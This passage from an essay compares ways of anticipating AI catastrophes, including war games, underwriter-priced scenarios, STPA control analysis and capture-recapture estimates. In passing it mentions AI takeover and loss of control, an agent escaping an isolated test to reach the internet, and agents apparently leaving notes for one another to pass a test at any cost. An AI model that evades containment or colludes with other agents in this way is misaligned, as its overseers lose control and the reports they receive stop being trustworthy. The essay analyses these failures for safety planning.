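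The war gamers would use AI players for the larger experiments, because hundreds of runs would take hours instead of months. They recommend comparing several models and several ways of prompting them, then calibrating the results against something outside the models. Calibration is the difficult step for an AI takeover, because there is nothing to calibrate against.

Varying the exercise is easier to justify when the aim is discovery. Each new version may expose something different, and an engineer can check a suspected fault even if it rarely came up.

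### Stories priced by underwriters

Players who have spent a day inside a scenario are poor judges of how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes leaving that estimate to a separate group of insurance underwriters, who price risk professionally. One team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and the underwriters would estimate how likely each story is over a given period and how much damage it would do. An agency would then combine the estimates, publish them with the story, and commission another.

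The idea comes from a form that American insurers must fill in under a federal terrorism insurance programme. Each insurer must estimate its losses from a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The precedent covers only the easier half of the proposal. Insurers can look up which of their customers have buildings in the contaminated zone, and they don't have to estimate how likely the bomb is. Underwriters pricing a rogue AI would have no such records and would also have to estimate the probability.

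The underlying model divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. Each new story moves one possibility out of the last group. For each kind of catastrophe, the underwriters estimate λ, the average number per year, and ξ, the average loss when one happens. The expected loss per year is λ × ξ, and the agency adds this up over all the kinds that have been observed or imagined.

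Suppose a story describes AI agents that stop bank payments for a week. The underwriters put it at once in a hundred years, with a loss of £500 million, so it adds £5 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who relies on past events might have thought of it anyway. If π is the chance that he would have, his estimate falls short by an average of

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

With π at 0.2, the shortfall is £4 million a year.

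Carpenter and colleagues call this shortfall the bias of the analyst who doesn't speculate, but they measure it against the underwriters' figure rather than the true expected cost. If the payment failure would really happen once in 10,000 years, its true expected cost is £50,000 a year. Leaving the story out would make an estimate £50,000 too low, while including it at the underwriters' price would make it £4.95 million too high. The mathematics therefore doesn't show that speculation improves an estimate, which depends on the underwriters being roughly right.

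They acknowledge that without a real catastrophe there is no "reality check" on the estimated losses, and they add an error term to allow for this. But they assume that the errors average out to zero, so they would cancel out over enough estimates. Vividness bias wouldn't cancel out, because it would push most of the estimates the same way.

They also consider alarmist stories. Separating the two jobs helps in that case, provided the underwriters mark down the most exaggerated stories enough. This is a sensible reason to keep the jobs apart and probably the proposal's best feature. Nobody has tried it yet, so we don't know whether real underwriters would be that sceptical about AI.

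The lack of loss data would make underwriters' mistakes hard to detect. Suppose companies have used a certain kind of agent for three years without a catastrophe. One underwriter puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 99.7 per cent on the lower estimate and 73 per cent (0.9³) on the higher one, so the record is unsurprising either way, even though the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Data on the size of losses would be scarcer still, and the underwriters' totals would omit catastrophes that nobody has imagined.

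Detail also makes it harder to estimate probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues want rich stories, partly because these show where somebody could have stepped in. But a bomb at a particular street corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so the underwriters must decide what wider class of events the story represents. If the class is too narrow, the total will be too low, and if two classes overlap, the agency will count some losses twice. The detail may also make the story seem more likely to the underwriters. One safeguard would be to give one group of underwriters the full story and another group a single sentence describing the outcome, then compare their probabilities.

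The proposal does little for slow failures, which the model leaves out by assumption. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also acknowledge that real disasters may come in clusters, that publishing the stories could help people or AI systems that are trying to cause harm, and that the writers may favour scenarios that come to mind easily or are too dramatic. They still expect biased speculation to do better than none, as long as it keeps producing new scenarios, and they suggest using varied teams and auditing how the stories are chosen.

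An organiser could test outside estimators on questions that will soon have answers, such as whether any large AI company will report within a year that an agent reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be isolated. Estimators who do badly on fifty questions like this shouldn't be asked to estimate how likely catastrophes are. Doing well is a reason to give an estimator some trust, but someone who is right about common incidents may still be wrong about rare ones.

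### Failures from a diagram

All these remedies begin with somebody's imagination, but safety engineers have methods that start from a description of the system. One of them, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), has attracted interest for AI. The engineer Nancy Leveson has developed it since 2004. STPA treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

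The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. She then draws the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to what and what information comes back. She asks the same questions about how each command could go wrong. The table applies these questions to the off switch of the bill-paying agent.

| What can go wrong with a command | The off switch |
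|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Both people who may authorise it are away |
| Giving it is itself unsafe | It stops the agent halfway through a batch, and nobody knows which suppliers have been paid |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff use it after the bank has sent the money |
| It ends too soon or goes on too long | Staff restore the agent's login before finding the hidden instructions |

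Finally, she works out how each of these could happen, and why a correct command might have no effect. Following the line from the switch to the bank would lead her to the scheduled payments, so she could find the developer's fault without anyone having to remember it. But the method is thorough only about what the analyst has drawn, so this works only if her diagram includes the bank's list of scheduled payments.

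No published trial appears to have compared STPA with a premortem or a game. The head-to-head tests compare it with older engineering methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, an analyst goes through a system part by part, asking how each could fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

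Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Every group used the same three safety analysis techniques, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of a collision. The students had to list safety requirements for the software.

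| Method | Share of requirements listed | Share of types of requirement covered | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 |

STPA did best on both counts, but the students also spent longest on it. Per minute of work, its lead over FMEA in the number of requirements shrinks from 36 per cent to 10 per cent. The researchers call the first column recall, which normally means the share of the true answers found, but they divided by everything the students reported using any of the three methods. The three shares add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that they counted a requirement twice if students found it with two methods. The first column therefore shows which method contributed more to the combined list, and the variety of types is better evidence that STPA directs attention to different places. There were three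 groups, so each method produced only three lists.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found much less difference. One researcher applied STPA and another applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a crash and then brakes. The researcher using STPA found 22 hazards and the one using FMEA found 21, with 13 in common, and the researchers roughly estimated that the methods took similar amounts of time. They concluded that the methods deliver similar results. The totals were similar, but nine hazards appeared only in the STPA list and eight only in the FMEA list, so a company using just one method would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards found. Because only one person applied each method, the differences may reflect the people as much as the methods.

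FMEA usually considers one cause at a time, so it tends to miss accidents in which sound parts interact badly. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner summarise an earlier case study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the standard aviation process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA found hazards involving software, human behaviour and operations that the standard process had omitted. Leveson invented STPA, so it would be good to have an independent replication.

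There is less evidence on AI systems. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) turns STPA into a guideline for analysing AI, applies it in three case studies, and reports that STPA's concepts apply readily to AI. Trials by students on a graduate course in responsible AI helped the researchers improve the guideline. The paper doesn't report how many real failures the guideline revealed that another method would have missed.

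Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the method to loss of control itself in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They provide prompts that link each part of a control loop to ways AI could weaken it, and try them on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They also consider how small, gradual faults in a control system can add up to loss of control, which few games have time to explore. But they have so far worked with a simple system, and haven't fully dealt with multiple agents, self-improving systems, or systems with no single controller. They call the method's use for artificial general intelligence an open question.

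The July attack on Hugging Face suggests how the two approaches might complement each other. A diagram of OpenAI's tests would have included a line for warnings from the staff who watched the agents to the leaders who could stop them, and an analyst would have had to consider what happens if a warning doesn't arrive. Games tend to skip dull failures like this. The same diagram would probably have shown 1,200 separate agents with no lines between them, because they were supposed to work alone. A player told to pass the test at any cost might have thought of leaving a note for the other agents.

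### Estimating what both groups missed

When two groups search the same system independently, the overlap between their lists can help estimate how much both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose one group lists 20 real failure modes, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second group has found 10 of the first group's 20, or half. If it has also found half of all the failures there are, its 15 must be half of the total, which makes 30. In general, for lists of length *a* and *b* with *c* items in common, the estimate is

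N = *a* × *b* / *c*,

or 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the groups have found 25 different failures, so about five remain unseen.

The comparison by Sulaman and colleagues can serve as a real example, though they didn't use it this way. Their lists give an estimated total of 22 × 21 / 13, or about 35.5 hazards, which suggests that both analysts missed five or six. The estimate depends on how people match the entries. One researcher first matched 12 hazards, and a colleague then found a thirteenth match. With only 12 matches, the estimate would have been 38.5, with seven or eight missed. Matching is even harder for loosely worded failures such as "nobody was in charge".

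The formula assumes that one group finding a failure doesn't make the other group more or less likely to find it. Vividness breaks that assumption. Suppose a system has 20 dramatic failures and 20 dull ones, and each group has an 80 per cent chance of finding each dramatic failure and a 10 per cent chance of finding each dull one. On average, each group lists 16 dramatic failures and two dull ones, 18 in all. About 13 failures appear on both lists, nearly all of them dramatic. The estimated total is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. Since the groups have found 23 different failures between them, they would conclude that only about two remain, when the true number is 17.

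When both groups favour the same failures, their lists overlap more, which lowers the formula's estimate of how many failures remain unfound. Shared blind spots are worse, because a failure that neither group could find has no effect on the estimate. If the system also had ten faults that only a banker would recognise, and neither group included a banker, the estimate would still be 25. Two teams of AI safety researchers who have read the same scenarios are therefore likely to underestimate how many failures they have missed.

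The estimate can also be too high. If one group looks only for fraud and the other only for software faults, their lists will overlap little however well they search. Entries that aren't real failures also raise the estimate, since two groups are unlikely to invent the same one. An organiser should give both groups the same broad task and remove false entries before making the estimate.

Researchers at Bell Laboratories tried this in the early 1990s, using capture-recapture on software inspections, in which several people separately read the same document and mark its faults. The overlap helped them judge whether a design was ready or needed another look. A 2000 evaluation by Lionel Briand and colleagues found that with too few inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimate could be far too low. They recommended a version that allows some faults to be easier to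 find than others, which needs more than two inspectors. Software engineers could check their estimates against the faults that turned up later. For an AI catastrophe, the estimate of unseen failures is best treated as a minimum, which can be a good reason to keep looking but, even when it is small, is a poor reason to stop.

### A trial of added discovery

Researchers could test whether any of these methods finds real failures that the others miss by randomly assigning teams to a premortem, a game or STPA and having them all examine the same AI system. It should be a real system that engineers can test, with some known faults that the engineers have not disclosed to the participants.

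Everyone would first write down the failures they expect. Each team would have the same number of people and the same total time, including training. Training time is included because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's students needed two hours of it for each method, while a manager can explain a premortem in five minutes. In the game, the players on both sides would count towards the team's size, as would the facilitator if he contributes ideas.

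Afterwards somebody outside the trial would pool the failure modes, merge duplicates and rewrite them in the same plain style, so that judges wouldn't know which method produced each one. Otherwise they would know, for example, that an entry mentioning "the fraud ring's second turn" came from a game. The judges would decide which failures are plausible and specific enough to check, and engineers would try to reproduce those on the real system.

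Each team's score would be the number of confirmed failures that weren't on its members' first lists. The researchers could also compare how often teams using each method found each failure. If 40 per cent of game teams found a particular failure but only 5 per cent of the other teams did, the game helped teams find it, even if the game teams' average score was no higher.

The trial would need far more teams than most organisers have assembled. Suppose the number of confirmed failures varies between teams with a standard deviation of two, and one method finds one more failure per team, on average, than another. Researchers conventionally call that difference, half a standard deviation, a medium effect. With four runs, two for each method, the gap between the averages would vary by chance with a standard deviation of two. The worse method would have the higher average in 31 per cent of such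 trials. A standard statistical test would detect the difference in about 6 per cent of them, barely more than the 5 per cent in which it would find a difference if the methods were equal.

The usual aim is 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that exists. The number of teams needed for each method is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For *d* = 0.5 this gives 63, and a small correction for having to estimate the spread makes it 64.

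| True difference, in standard deviations | Teams needed for each method |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 394 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 26 |
| 1.3 | 11 |

The torpedo experiment had about ten teams for each method, so it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was very large. It did find differences, but small trials that find a real effect often overestimate it by chance, so the premortem's true advantage is probably smaller than the experiment measured.

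Testing three methods with 64 teams each would take 192 teams, or 960 people in teams of five. Comparing all three pairs properly requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the number to about 85 teams per method. If 960 people each gave four hours at $150 an hour, their time would cost $576,000. That is a lot for an academic study, but only about 0.25% of the cost of Millennium Challenge.

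Comparing methods would take fewer teams if each team used more than one method, each on a different system. If a team that does well with one method tends to do well with another (a correlation of 0.5), comparing two methods takes about 34 teams instead of 128. But a team that has learned to draw a control structure will still know how when it starts its premortem. Varying the order would spread this effect between the methods without removing it.

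Later incidents could provide a further check, but a weaker one than the engineers' tests, because a company ought to fix any serious fault it learns of from the trial, and a fixed fault causes no incidents. Incidents would be more useful for finding failures that no team listed. Researchers could compare the number of these failures with the capture-recapture estimate to find out how far too low the estimate was.
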